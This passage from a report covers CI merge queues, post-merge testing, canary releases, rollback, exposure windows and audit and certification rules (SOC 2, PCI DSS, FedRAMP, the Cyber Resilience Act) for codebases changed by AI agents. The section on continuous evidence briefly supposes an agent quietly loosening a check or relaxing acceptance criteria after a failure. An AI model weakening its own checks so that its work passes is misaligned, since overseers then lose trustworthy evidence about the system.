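It could also test H + C2 from the start, so a result is ready in either case. But preparing for every outcome of n changes takes 2ⁿ − 1 test runs, which is 7 for three changes and 1,023 for ten. Uber therefore trained a model on past changes to predict which ones would pass, and the system runs the combinations it is most likely to need. If every change has an independent 95% chance of passing, a test of the tenth change that assumes the nine ahead of it will pass is useful 63% of the time.

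Uber also works out which changes can affect each other. A build system divides code into targets, which it builds separately. According to *Keeping master green at scale* (2019), a summary of the Uber paper, two changes conflict, roughly, if they affect a common target. Changes that share no target can merge in parallel. This rule is sensible for builds and tests but a poor guide to security. The web shop's emailed links and its error log might share no target, yet together they exposed customers' orders.

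Speculation wastes machine time when the predictions change. Juloori, Lin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *CI at Scale* that SubmitQueue was aborting 40 to 65% of its builds. Uber then stopped running builds for the less probable combinations of changes. It also improved a shortcut that lets a small change overtake a slow one if the small change gets the same result with and without the slow one. CI resource use fell by about 53%, and the 95th-percentile waiting time fell by 37%. Juloori and colleagues note that the simpler queues sold by GitHub and GitLab prepare only for the case in which every change passes, so after a failure they have to retest the changes behind it.

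A merge queue protects the main version only if it merges exactly what it tested. Plushcap's *A merge queue is critical infrastructure. Build it accordingly* summarises a post by Danjou about a fault in GitHub's merge queue one April. For more than four hours, the queue merged code that differed from the code it had tested, and no alert went off. Danjou's company sells a rival queue, but his point applies to any product. A team can detect this kind of fault by comparing a hash of the tested files with a hash of the merged files after every merge.

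### Anthropic's move to testing after merge

Anthropic says it merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and 30,000 a day in September, figures that GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) repeats. In a post of 13 October, the company said it had replaced Git for its main repository with its own system, Scion. Anthropic's CI service alone copies code out of the repository about 25 million times a day, or roughly 830 times per merged change.

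Hundreds or even thousands of changes can merge during a single test run, according to *Anthropic remplace Git par son système interne Scion*, a French report on the post. A merge queue that locks the whole repository for each merge cannot work at that rate. @IT reports that Anthropic now concentrates on automated tests between merge and deployment, and that Claude repairs the resulting conflicts. The Claude Code team, however, has a merge queue that reruns all checks, so the company apparently uses different arrangements for different code.

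Under this arrangement, a check that passed before the merge applies to a version of the program that other changes have since altered. The decisive gate comes before deployment and covers a whole batch of changes at once.

Testing merged changes in batches takes fewer runs than testing each one separately. At 30,000 merges a day, a team that tests the newest version every ten minutes covers about 208 changes per run and needs 144 runs a day instead of 30,000. When a run fails because of one faulty change, the team can find it by repeatedly halving the batch and testing again.

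1. Start from the last version that passed, and add the first 104 changes.
2. Run the failed test. If it fails again, the fault is among these 104. If it passes, the fault is among the other 104.
3. Halve the remaining group in the same way until one change is left.

Finding a faulty change by repeatedly halving the batch takes about eight further runs, because eight halvings can separate up to 256 changes. Even if every batch contained exactly one faulty change, the team would need only about 1,300 runs a day. But eight ten-minute runs take 80 minutes, during which another 1,667 changes merge. With enough machines for 14 parallel runs, the team can divide the batch into 15 groups in one round and find the faulty change in a second round, after 20 minutes.

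Unreliable tests can lead the search to the wrong change. If a test gives the wrong result 5% of the time, the chance that all eight runs are right is 66%, so about one search in three identifies the wrong change. Running the test three times at each step and taking the majority result raises the chance to about 94%, but requires 24 runs instead of eight. A false failure can also trigger a search when nothing is broken.

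Halving also works badly when several changes are at fault. It finds only one of them, so the batch still fails after the team removes that change, and the search has to start again. The table shows how quickly this becomes common, assuming that changes break the tests independently.

| Share of changes that break a test | Faulty changes expected in a batch of 208 | Chance that the whole batch passes |
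|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 98% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 81% |
| 1% | 2.1 | 12% |
| 5% | 10.4 | Less than 0.01% |

Testing each half of a batch separately may miss a failure that occurs only when two changes are combined, as with the web shop's two edits. Adding the changes in order, as in the steps above, does find the failure, but it points to the later edit. Whoever fixes it may not realise that the earlier edit also removed a check.

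A team that tests in large batches therefore still needs quick checks before the merge, to keep the share of faulty changes low. Some developers no longer require changes to pass checks before merging. Danjou's *Steve Yegge Deleted the Wrong Thing* describes how Yegge, who runs about forty agents on an online game, dropped this requirement for its main version when the agents reached some 250 commits a day. Danjou agrees that merging one pull request at a time cannot keep up with agents, but argues that Yegge gave up what makes problems easy to fix. In *Merge queues built for humans*, Danjou proposes testing speculatively, as Uber does.

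A broken main version is mostly harmless to security if the team releases only versions that have passed their tests. However, it also blocks urgent security fixes, because they are built on the failing code. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues list delayed security patches among the problems a broken main version causes.

### Canary releases and feature flags

Once a version has passed, a canary release limits how many people get it at first. If the web shop handles a million requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new version, the canary receives 10,000 a day. A fault that breaks one request in 1,000 will cause about ten errors on the first day, but one that breaks one in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing that day.

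This method catches security faults that disrupt ordinary use, such as a login change that locks out legitimate customers or a memory error that crashes the server on normal input. It would not catch the missing ownership check, even if more customers received the version, because none of them would see an error.

The canary doesn't contain this flaw well either, because it restricts who can use the new code but not whose data the code can reach. Both versions normally use the same database, so one person in the 1% group could download every customer's orders. An attacker who opens 300 accounts has a 95% chance of getting at least one into a randomly chosen 1% group. Releasing to employees first is safer if outsiders cannot reach the new version.

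With a feature flag, the shop can deploy the new download route switched off, turn it on for a few customers, and turn it off again within seconds if something goes wrong. A flag doesn't detect problems by itself, but turning the feature off can help identify the cause if the errors then stop.

A flag can also hide a flaw from the team while attackers can still reach it. If the flag only removes a download button from the page, the route behind the button still works for anyone who types its address, so the server has to check the flag on every request. Turning on a flag changes what the program does without a pull request, and two features that are each safe alone can be dangerous when both are enabled. With 200 flags there are 19,900 pairs, so a team has to remove old flags and treat a change to any flag that affects permissions or private data like a code change.

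### Monitoring and automatic rollback

Runtime monitoring records errors, response times and activity on the live system and raises an alert when something looks abnormal. It can detect some attacks that exploit unknown flaws, for example when one account requests 5,000 order files in numerical sequence or a server starts sending data to an unfamiliar address. An attacker who wants only one competitor's orders may go undetected, because a single request for them looks like any other.

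The web shop can do better by recording both the logged-in customer and the owner of each requested file, then raising an alert whenever they differ. This applies the ownership test's rule to real requests, including those to routes the test can't call. But the alert comes only after someone requests another customer's file, and by then the file may already have been sent. Blocking the request prevents that and turns the rule into a permission check.

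Anthropic also uses Claude to watch individual components of its infrastructure and report odd behaviour. According to @IT, the company finds that these agents notice subtle problems that people used to overlook. It gives no count of what they caught or missed.

During a canary release, the deployment system monitors the new version's error rates and response times and compares them with those of the old version. If the difference passes a set limit, automatic rollback returns all traffic to the old version.

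Rollback therefore responds only to security faults that monitoring detects. It quickly reverses a login change that starts rejecting valid passwords, but not a change that leaves a download route open to unauthorized users, because the route still works without errors.

A rollback can bring back a flaw that the team had fixed. At 310 changes a day and one release an hour, each release contains about 13 changes. If one of them raises the error rate, the rollback removes all 13, including any security repair. Feature flags reduce this risk because the team can turn off one feature and leave the other changes in place. Teams can also mark releases that contain security repairs, so that an automatic rollback to an older version alerts a person.

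### Honeycomb and the claude.ai sprint

Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring live systems, reports in *30 to 70 PRs a Day* that its merges on a peak weekday rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. The average over all calendar days is roughly half the peak. The company doesn't attribute the whole rise to AI, because it was also hiring and reorganising in this period.

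Incidents rose too. Honeycomb had about 18.5 a quarter in 2024, 32 in the first quarter of 2026 (1.7 times the 2024 level) and 53 in the second (2.9 times). The first-quarter figure looked like an improvement because throughput was about 2.5 times its baseline. After the second quarter, Honeycomb concludes that incidents grow about in line with the number of changes.

That is a fair summary of the whole period, but it doesn't explain the second quarter, when incidents rose by two thirds from the previous quarter while throughput, by Honeycomb's own adjusted measure, stayed roughly flat. Some of the incidents may have come from code merged earlier, and two quarters are too few to establish a trend. Still, a manager who plans for incidents to grow only as fast as merges may be too optimistic.

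Honeycomb reports no spectacular failure caused by AI, such as a deleted database. It credits barriers between components, code reviews, scheduled releases, feature flags and narrow access rights with keeping the effects of each outage small. The company had not let AI approve any changes by itself, so its record also reflects human review. The incident count doesn't distinguish security problems from other causes and, like a revert rate, leaves out flaws that nobody has noticed.

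Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* describes a shorter and even more favourable example from Anthropic, a two-week sprint in August 2026 in which Claude found and fixed slow parts of claude.ai and its desktop app. The team merged more than 3,000 changes, about 215 a day, and people approved every one. Engineers put risky changes behind nearly 200 short-lived feature flags, removed more than half of the flags by the end of the sprint, and released the riskiest changes to employees first.

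Anthropic says that none of the changes caused a customer-facing incident or a rollback. By the rule used for audits, zero events in 3,000 changes puts the rate of such events below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, if the changes are independent and the team would have noticed every event. Performance work also suits automated checking, because the program should run faster but otherwise behave the same. On one heavily used path, the team had its CI service count processor instructions and reject any change that increased the count.

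The same measures would miss a speed-up that removed a permission check. Permission checks take time, and an agent looking for unnecessary work could mistake one for a repeated calculation. The page would load faster, the instruction count would fall, and customers would see no reason to complain.

Revert rates on the Claude Code team have a similar limit, because they reflect only faults that somebody noticed. Help Net Security reports encouraging figures from Anthropic for June to September, when the number of merged pull requests more than doubled and the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, total reverts would still have risen by a fifth.

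### Repeated scans of the whole codebase

After release, a scan of the whole codebase can find a silent flaw even if no one has exploited it. The scan can use static analysis, a list of vulnerable libraries, or an AI reviewer. Repeating it can catch newly published vulnerabilities in libraries, flaws that a new rule or a better model can detect, and flaws that arose when recent changes combined with old code.

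Airbnb's tests suggested that whole-codebase audits can also find flaws that a model misses when it starts from a diff. Their cost depends on the size of the codebase and how often the team runs them, so a nightly scan costs about the same whether 310 or 30,000 changes merged that day.

A scan stays silent about anything its rules or model don't recognise. It may also miss settings outside the repository, such as the list of contractors who can open the error log. If a static analyser overlooks the unprotected download route tonight, it will overlook it tomorrow too, unless somebody changes the analyser or the code. A language model might find it on another run, because its results vary. If a scan runs every T days and each run has an independent chance r of finding a given flaw, then

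average days until detection = T × (1/r − 1/2)

With r = 50%, that is 10.5 days for a weekly scan and 1.5 days for a daily scan. The formula gives too short a time for flaws in the model's blind spots, for which r may be zero.

### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which users or attackers can reach a flaw in released software. It begins when the first release makes the flaw reachable and ends when the repair is running everywhere the flawed code ran:

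exposure window = time from release to detection + time from detection to completed repair

The window also determines how many flaws are open at once. If new flaws reach users at a steady rate, the average number open equals the number released per day multiplied by the average window in days. In the earlier illustration, the team with 310 changes a day missed about 4.1 flaws a day in review. The table assumes that all of these flaws reach users and that each scan, if the team runs any, finds half of the flaws still open.

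| Illustrative case | Days to detection | Days to repair | Exposure window in days | Flaws open at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scans, and someone notices by chance | 180 | 0.2 | 180.2 | 739 |
| Weekly scan | 10.5 | 0.2 | 10.7 | 44 |
| Daily scan | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 7 |
| Daily scan, slow repairs | 1.5 | 30 | 31.5 | 129 |

Frequent scans help little if repairs are slow. Developers at Facebook fixed almost none of the findings on the lists produced overnight, so a team should give every finding an owner and a deadline. Agents can write many of the repairs, but each repair has to pass the same checks as any other change, because a rushed security fix can introduce a new flaw.

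Faster detection and repair can also offset some of the growth in volume. To keep the number of open flaws constant while growing from 100 to 310 changes a day, the illustrative team would have to cut the average time a flaw stays open by about 73%. That may be easier than finding enough reviewers. However, the calculation assumes that a flaw open for ten days is ten times as bad as one open for a day. If an attacker needs only one minute to copy the order database, the two flaws may do equal harm.

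### What rollback cannot undo

Rolling back to an old version restores the program on the company's own servers but does not affect copies that other people already hold. If a change publishes an access key, removing the line leaves the key in the repository's history and in every copy made since. If an attacker has downloaded orders, closing the route they used protects only the orders not yet taken. If the company publishes a library with a flaw, or with malicious code that got in during the build, withdrawing it stops new downloads from the official source, but customers who installed it still run it.

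A check is useful only if it runs before the harm it targets becomes irreversible, which often happens before release.

| Harm | When it becomes irreversible | Check needed before then | Work left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret in the code | Someone else can read the repository copy | Secret scan on the developer's machine | Replace the secret and trace its use |
| Malicious package or pipeline edit | It first runs on a machine that holds passwords | Human approval of new packages and pipeline edits | Replace every password on the machine and rebuild |
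| Missing permission check | An outsider first reaches the code, including in a canary | Ownership test and security review | Find out whose data left and inform them |
| Flawed public package | The first customer installs it | Tests, security review and provenance | Withdraw it, warn users and publish a repair |
| Database change that destroys data | The change first runs on live data | Trial on a copy, and a backup that the team has restored successfully | Restore the data and recreate later entries |

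Anthropic's approach of testing after merge and before deployment can meet the requirements in the last three rows if nobody can release a version while its tests are still running. It comes too late for the first two, because thousands of employees and agents may be able to read a secret as soon as it merges, and a malicious package can steal passwords while it is being tested.

Long test suites, extended fuzzing and whole-codebase scans can mostly run after the merge. Secret scans, approval of new packages or pipeline edits, and human review of changes in the highest risk tier have to come before it. The ownership test takes less than a minute, so the web shop can run it before the merge and again on the combined version before release. The machines that run the tests should hold no live passwords, because they may execute code that nobody has read.

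## Audit and certification rules for software that changes daily

The sixth assumption behind a passed gate is that an assessment stays valid until the next one. A company can rely less on this assumption by scanning its own code every night. Its customers usually can't scan it, so they depend on an auditor's report or a certificate that may be a year old. At 310 changes a day, the illustrative team merges about 113,000 changes between annual audits.

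Rules for external audits and certification follow three designs. In the first, the company approves every change and an auditor later checks that it did. In the second, an assessment remains valid until the company makes a significant change, which requires notice or a new assessment. In the third, the company keeps supplying evidence about the system as it currently runs.

### Approval of every change

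Many business customers ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 audit report, which is based on the American Institute of CPAs' *Trust Services Criteria* (2017, with revised explanatory points from 2022). Criterion CC8.1 requires a company to authorise, document, test and approve changes to its software, infrastructure, data and procedures. It doesn't mention a human author or a second person. The company writes its own controls, and the auditor tests whether they are suitable and whether the company follows them. If the company's policy requires a person other than the author to approve every change, the auditor checks that this happens. A policy that lets an agent approve low-risk changes could also satisfy CC8.1 if the auditor accepts the design.

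A SOC 2 Type II report covers how the controls worked over a period, often three to twelve months. Auditors usually check a sample of changes. If 1% of changes bypassed the gate, a random sample of 25 would contain none of them 78% of the time. Recalculating the gate for every merge, as Manji did at Bashi AI, removes the sampling error but still doesn't show who made each decision.

PCI DSS, the standard for businesses that handle payment cards, is more specific. Version 4.0.1 dates from June 2024, and the last of its postponed requirements took effect on 31 March 2025. Requirement 6.2.3 calls for a manual or automated review, or both, of the company's own code to find vulnerabilities before release. For manual reviews, requirement 6.2.3.1 adds that the reviewers must be people other than the code's author, must know secure coding, and must get management's approval before release. A fully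 automated review avoids these extra conditions, but requirement 6.5.1 still calls for documented approval by authorised parties for every change to a live system.

The standard predates the widespread use of coding agents and doesn't specify who counts as the author of an agent's change, so it is unclear whether the developer who assigned the work may review it.

### DORA's findings on outside approval

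Some companies also require approval from outside the team, by a senior manager or a change advisory board, a committee that decides which changes may go live. At 310 changes a day over a five-day week, a board that meets for two hours a week would have less than five seconds per change.

The research programme DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), now part of Google, has surveyed software professionals about such approvals. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) reports that teams with external approval deployed less often, took longer to get changes live and restored service more slowly. External approval did not correlate with the change failure rate, the share of releases that disrupt service and need a fix. Teams that used peer review or had no approval process performed better. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes made no detectable difference.

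DORA's 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report found that respondents whose organisations required external approval for significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. It found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. The roughly 1,000 respondents were not a random sample, because DORA recruited them through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. They rated statements about how their organisation worked and estimated their team's delivery figures. The researchers then grouped teams by performance and used a statistical model to look for relationships.

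This is good evidence that approval boards are associated with slow delivery. It doesn't show that they are useless for security, because delivery measures such as revert rates miss vulnerabilities that don't disrupt service.

The lack of correlation with failures is also hard to interpret, because organisations may set up boards after serious failures. Suppose that, without a board, 10% of releases would fail at companies with fragile systems and 5% at other companies. If only the fragile companies have boards, and the boards prevent half of their failures, both groups end up at 5%. A survey would find no relationship even though the boards work. It is also possible that the boards don't work, since a board that sees only a short description of each change is unlikely to find a missing permission check. DORA's results therefore support replacing boards that delay changes without examining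 them, but they provide little evidence on whether a security specialist should review a change to the login code.

### Reassessment after a significant change

Under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, each certificate covers one exact version. A laboratory tests that version against a written list of security claims, and a certification body issues the certificate. When the product changes, the manufacturer describes the effects in an impact analysis. A shorter procedure can extend the certificate to the new version if the changes are minor, but major changes require re-evaluation. Most of the standard applies equally to code from people and agents. At the two highest of its seven assurance levels, however, the person who accepts an item into the managed code must not be the one who developed it.

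The EU has run its own certification scheme based on Common Criteria since February 2025, with certificates that normally last up to five years. Under an amendment published on EUR-Lex, if a product fails reassessment, the certification body should withdraw the certificate and may issue a new one with a different scope. Manufacturers can also have their patching procedure evaluated in advance, which helps with urgent repairs, but a certificate for one version is still poorly suited to a product that changes every hour.

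The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products and the remote services they need to function. It generally does not cover a website on its own. According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), duties to report vulnerabilities and incidents have applied since 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products that reached the market before the December date must meet those other duties only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards. After any substantial modification, the manufacturer must establish again that the product complies, which it can do itself for most products.

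The Act, as reproduced by SpringLex (2024), defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that affects compliance with the essential security requirements or alters the product's intended purpose. Prighter's *Recital 39* explains that a software update can be substantial if it changes the nature of the hazard or raises the level of risk, but a security update that lowers the risk and leaves the purpose unchanged is not. Prighter's *Recital 42* adds that maintenance isn't necessarily substantial, whereas an upgrade may be. These criteria concern a change's effects, regardless of who wrote the code.

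In the official text on EUR-Lex, lawmakers asked the European Commission for guidance on the term. The Commission published a draft in March 2026 and adopted the final version on 27 July, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The guidance isn't binding, though Jones Day expects authorities to consult it. In *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026), the Cybersecurity Coalition welcomes revisions that make routine security fixes less likely to trigger heavy duties, which would fall on the companies it represents.

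FedRAMP, the US government's programme for certifying cloud services that federal agencies use, has moved from asking permission to giving notice. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) offered notifications as a replacement for change requests, with the aim that most services on the older certification route, called Rev5, would adopt them by the end of 2026. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets out three categories:

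- Routine recurring changes need no notice. Examples include normal fixes and improvements from a regular development cycle.
- Adaptive changes need notice within 10 business days after completion. They include unusually large feature improvements and updates that are known to break something.
- Transformative changes, such as moving to a different hosting provider, need notice 30 and again 10 business days before work starts, with further notices afterwards.

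The rules state that routine changes often happen without human intervention, and they allow for changes with no human author. However, a notification must include the name and title of whoever approved the change, which implies a human approver. Services on the newer 20x route can have been certified under these rules since 4 July 2026. The rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027 for Rev5 services and for services that already hold a 20x certificate. Rev5 services have a grace period until 1 June, and existing 20x certificate holders have one until their next independent assessment.

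One of FedRAMP's examples of an adaptive change is a feature that took several weeks to develop. An agent might write the same feature in an afternoon, and the rules include no guidance on whether to count the time a human developer would need or the time the agent took.

### Three changes under each rule

Suppose the company behind the web shop now sells its order software to businesses and government agencies, as a hosted service that takes card payments and comes with an app. Its agents make three kinds of change:

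1. They correct a spelling mistake on a help page.
2. They replace the library that encrypts stored orders with a different one that meets the same standards.
3. They make four small edits over a month. The first lets support staff see a list of all order numbers. The second gives resellers' employees the support role, so that they can look up delivery dates for their own customers. The third lets anyone who can see a list export it. The fourth adds the contents of each order to exported files, because accountants asked for them.

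After the fourth edit, any reseller's employee can download the contents of every customer's orders. The table shows how the rules would probably treat each change.

| Rule | Spelling correction | New encryption library | Four edits over a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, CC8.1 | The company's usual approval | The same, plus any extra steps in its own policy | Four separate approvals |
| PCI DSS | Review and approval before release | The same, plus a check of all affected requirements if the change is significant | Four separate reviews |
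| Common Criteria | Extension of the certificate to the new version | Probably re-evaluation | Minor one at a time, probably major together |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Not substantial | Not substantial if the risk stays the same or falls | Not obviously substantial one at a time, probably substantial together |
| FedRAMP change rules | Routine, no notice | Adaptive, notice within 10 business days of completion | Four routine changes, no notice |

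How FedRAMP classes a change to the encryption library depends on the details. The change would be routine if the agents had only updated the existing library to a patched version. If the new library didn't meet the same standards as the old one, the change would no longer match FedRAMP's example of an adaptive change, and the company would have to reassess it.

The four edits escape any rule that compares each change only with the version just before it. If R(S) is the risk of the system in state S, and T is the increase in risk that triggers a reassessment, all of these can be true at once:

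R(S₁) − R(S₀) < T, R(S₂) − R(S₁) < T, and so on for every edit, while R(S₄) − R(S₀) > T

With a threshold of 10 points, four edits that each add 4 points raise the risk by 16 without triggering anything, because each edit is measured against the version just before it. A patient attacker or a busy team of agents can therefore raise the risk by any amount through small edits. The same weakness lets flaws build up across successive changes, but here it lets the system keep a certificate that no longer describes it.

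Comparing the current system with the last assessed version fixes this part of the problem. Common Criteria makes that comparison if the manufacturer writes one impact analysis for the whole month, because the analysis starts from the certified version. The Cyber Resilience Act's definition refers to "a change" and doesn't specify whether to add up a series of changes. The Act does require protection against unauthorised access, so by the end of the month the app and its service would probably no longer comply, whichever edit the manufacturer blames. FedRAMP's change rules have no step for adding up routine changes.

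PCI DSS also requires a review of user accounts and their access rights every six months. The reviewer might catch the resellers' accounts, but only if they know what the support role can now export. A list of accounts and roles would look the same before and after the last two edits.

### Continuous evidence under FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP's 20x programme comes closest to the third design. It judges a service partly by Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of what should be true of the running system. The four indicators on changes in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) require the provider to log and monitor changes, redeploy from version-controlled files where reasonable, test automatically throughout deployment, and keep reviewing whether its change procedures work. None requires a person to approve each change.

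FedRAMP (2026) defines four certification classes, from A (least strict) to D (most strict). A Class C provider needs at least two automated methods for checking each indicator, and a Class D provider needs four. Class A instead accepts a recent outside assessment, such as a SOC 2 Type II report, plus evidence on a shorter list of rules.

FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires 20x providers to check their machines and software at least every seven days in Class B and every three days in Class C. Rev5 providers in Classes C and D must do so monthly. At 310 changes a day, 930 changes would merge between checks on the three-day schedule and about 9,300 on the monthly one. The rules are mandatory from 7 December 2026, and FedRAMP plans to revoke the certification of services that still don't follow them after 7 March 2027.

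This approach has a better chance of catching the four edits because it examines the resulting system. One indicator requires the provider to keep reviewing whether each user can access only what they need. FedRAMP also counts an outdated description of a security control as a vulnerability that the provider must find and fix. If the company's records say that resellers see only their own customers' orders, the fourth edit makes those records false.

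A script that compares accounts with a staff list will miss the problem, but a test that logs in as a reseller's employee and tries to export another customer's orders will catch it. FedRAMP similarly distinguishes verification, which confirms that a measure is in place, from validation, which confirms that it works. In the firewall example in FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), reading the firewall's rules is verification, and measuring whether it blocks traffic is validation.

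### What continuous evidence must contain

A green tick on a dashboard can't replace an assessment, because a reader can't tell what passed, on which version, or whether the result still applies. A usable record for the web shop's ownership test might look like this:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Property claimed | No customer can fetch another customer's private records through any route in the program's own list |
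| Revision | Hash of the running build, with the versions of the permission settings and feature flags |
| Check and its version | Ownership test, version 14, with the hash of its list of public routes |
| Result | 387 routes refused access, 12 public routes skipped, 1 exception |
| Exception | Support tool, accepted by the head of security until 31 January 2027 |
| End of validity | After 24 hours, or as soon as the build, settings, test or list changes |

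The property has to be narrow enough for the check to establish it. "Access control works" is too broad because it also covers employees' permissions, which this test doesn't check. The revision has to include settings such as feature flags, because they can also open a route.

The check's version matters because a later version may be weaker. If the check passed at versions 14 and 15, a reader needs to know whether an agent loosened it in between. Koch would freeze the acceptance criteria before checking starts, so that a team can't respond to a failure by relaxing the criteria in the same round. The result should include counts as well as a verdict, because a check that failed to load the list of routes and tried none would also report no errors.

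Koch separates several kinds of exception that teams often treat as the same. A waiver suspends a requirement for a limited time and scope, a concession accepts a known fault in one case, and a deferral leaves the work unresolved and doesn't permit a release. When a valid exception opens a gate, Koch's scheme records the result as "waived", never as a pass. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires that a senior official accept the provider's reason for not following a rule. Class C providers must also keep daily results for up to a year, so an assessor can see whether a control failed for three weeks and recovered just before the audit.

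Evidence can expire on a set date or after an event, such as an edit to the permission code. Event-based expiry covers the dependencies that the team knows about. Koch lists source code, requirements, tools, environments and AI models among these dependencies. Switching to a new model could invalidate an AI review but would not affect a signed build record. If the list of dependencies is incomplete, Koch would recheck more of the evidence instead of assuming that nothing has changed. An expiry date is still necessary to account for events that leave no trace in the company's systems, such as the discovery of a new attack technique.

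Cheap checks can simply run again after every change. Expensive evidence, such as two weeks of attack testing by specialists, doesn't last long in a fast-moving system:

average days until evidence expires = 1 ÷ (changes per day × share of changes that affect it)

At 310 changes a day, the specialists' findings expire after about three days if one change in a thousand touches code they tested, and in less than eight hours if one in a hundred does. The team can extend this by keeping the sensitive code small and stable, or by asking the specialists to examine what changed since their last visit. FedRAMP takes the second approach for new applicants. A provider's independent assessment must be less than three months old when it applies, but an assessor can refresh one up to nine months old by reviewing the changes since then. The illustrative team would merge about 85,000 changes in nine months.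 Nobody could read every diff, so the assessor would have to compare the two states of the system.

### The case for periodic outside assessment

Even FedRAMP 20x requires providers in Classes B to D to include every Key Security Indicator in an independent assessment at least once a year.

One reason is independence. A company that produces its own evidence chooses the checks, runs the machines and can usually edit the records or, as at Bashi AI, suspend the rules. Signed provenance makes later tampering easier to detect, but the company still chooses what to sign. Koch's grades of independence rise from a self-check by the same agent to review by a separate, qualified organisation. A second AI call with a different prompt or model doesn't by itself reach the top two grades. Outside assessors aren't perfectly independent either, because the companies they assess often pay them.

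Outsiders can also question the design. Automated checks test only the properties on a list, so somebody has to ask whether the list is right. An assessor who asks why resellers share a role with support staff could find the web shop's problem without reading any of the four edits, even if every check had passed. FedRAMP encourages such questions by telling assessors to discuss decisions with the provider's experts and then test what the experts say.

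The value of the visit depends on what the assessor examines. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires assessors to examine the security measures themselves, including code where appropriate, and not just documents or screenshots. An earlier pilot text, FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, also had them evaluate the automated checks for effectiveness, completeness, integrity and coverage. Evaluating the checks is a better use of a few weeks than sampling 25 approvals from 113,000. An assessor could remove an ownership check in a copy of the web shop and see whether the evidence shows a failure. If the record still showed a pass, the previous year's passes for that property would be weak evidence.
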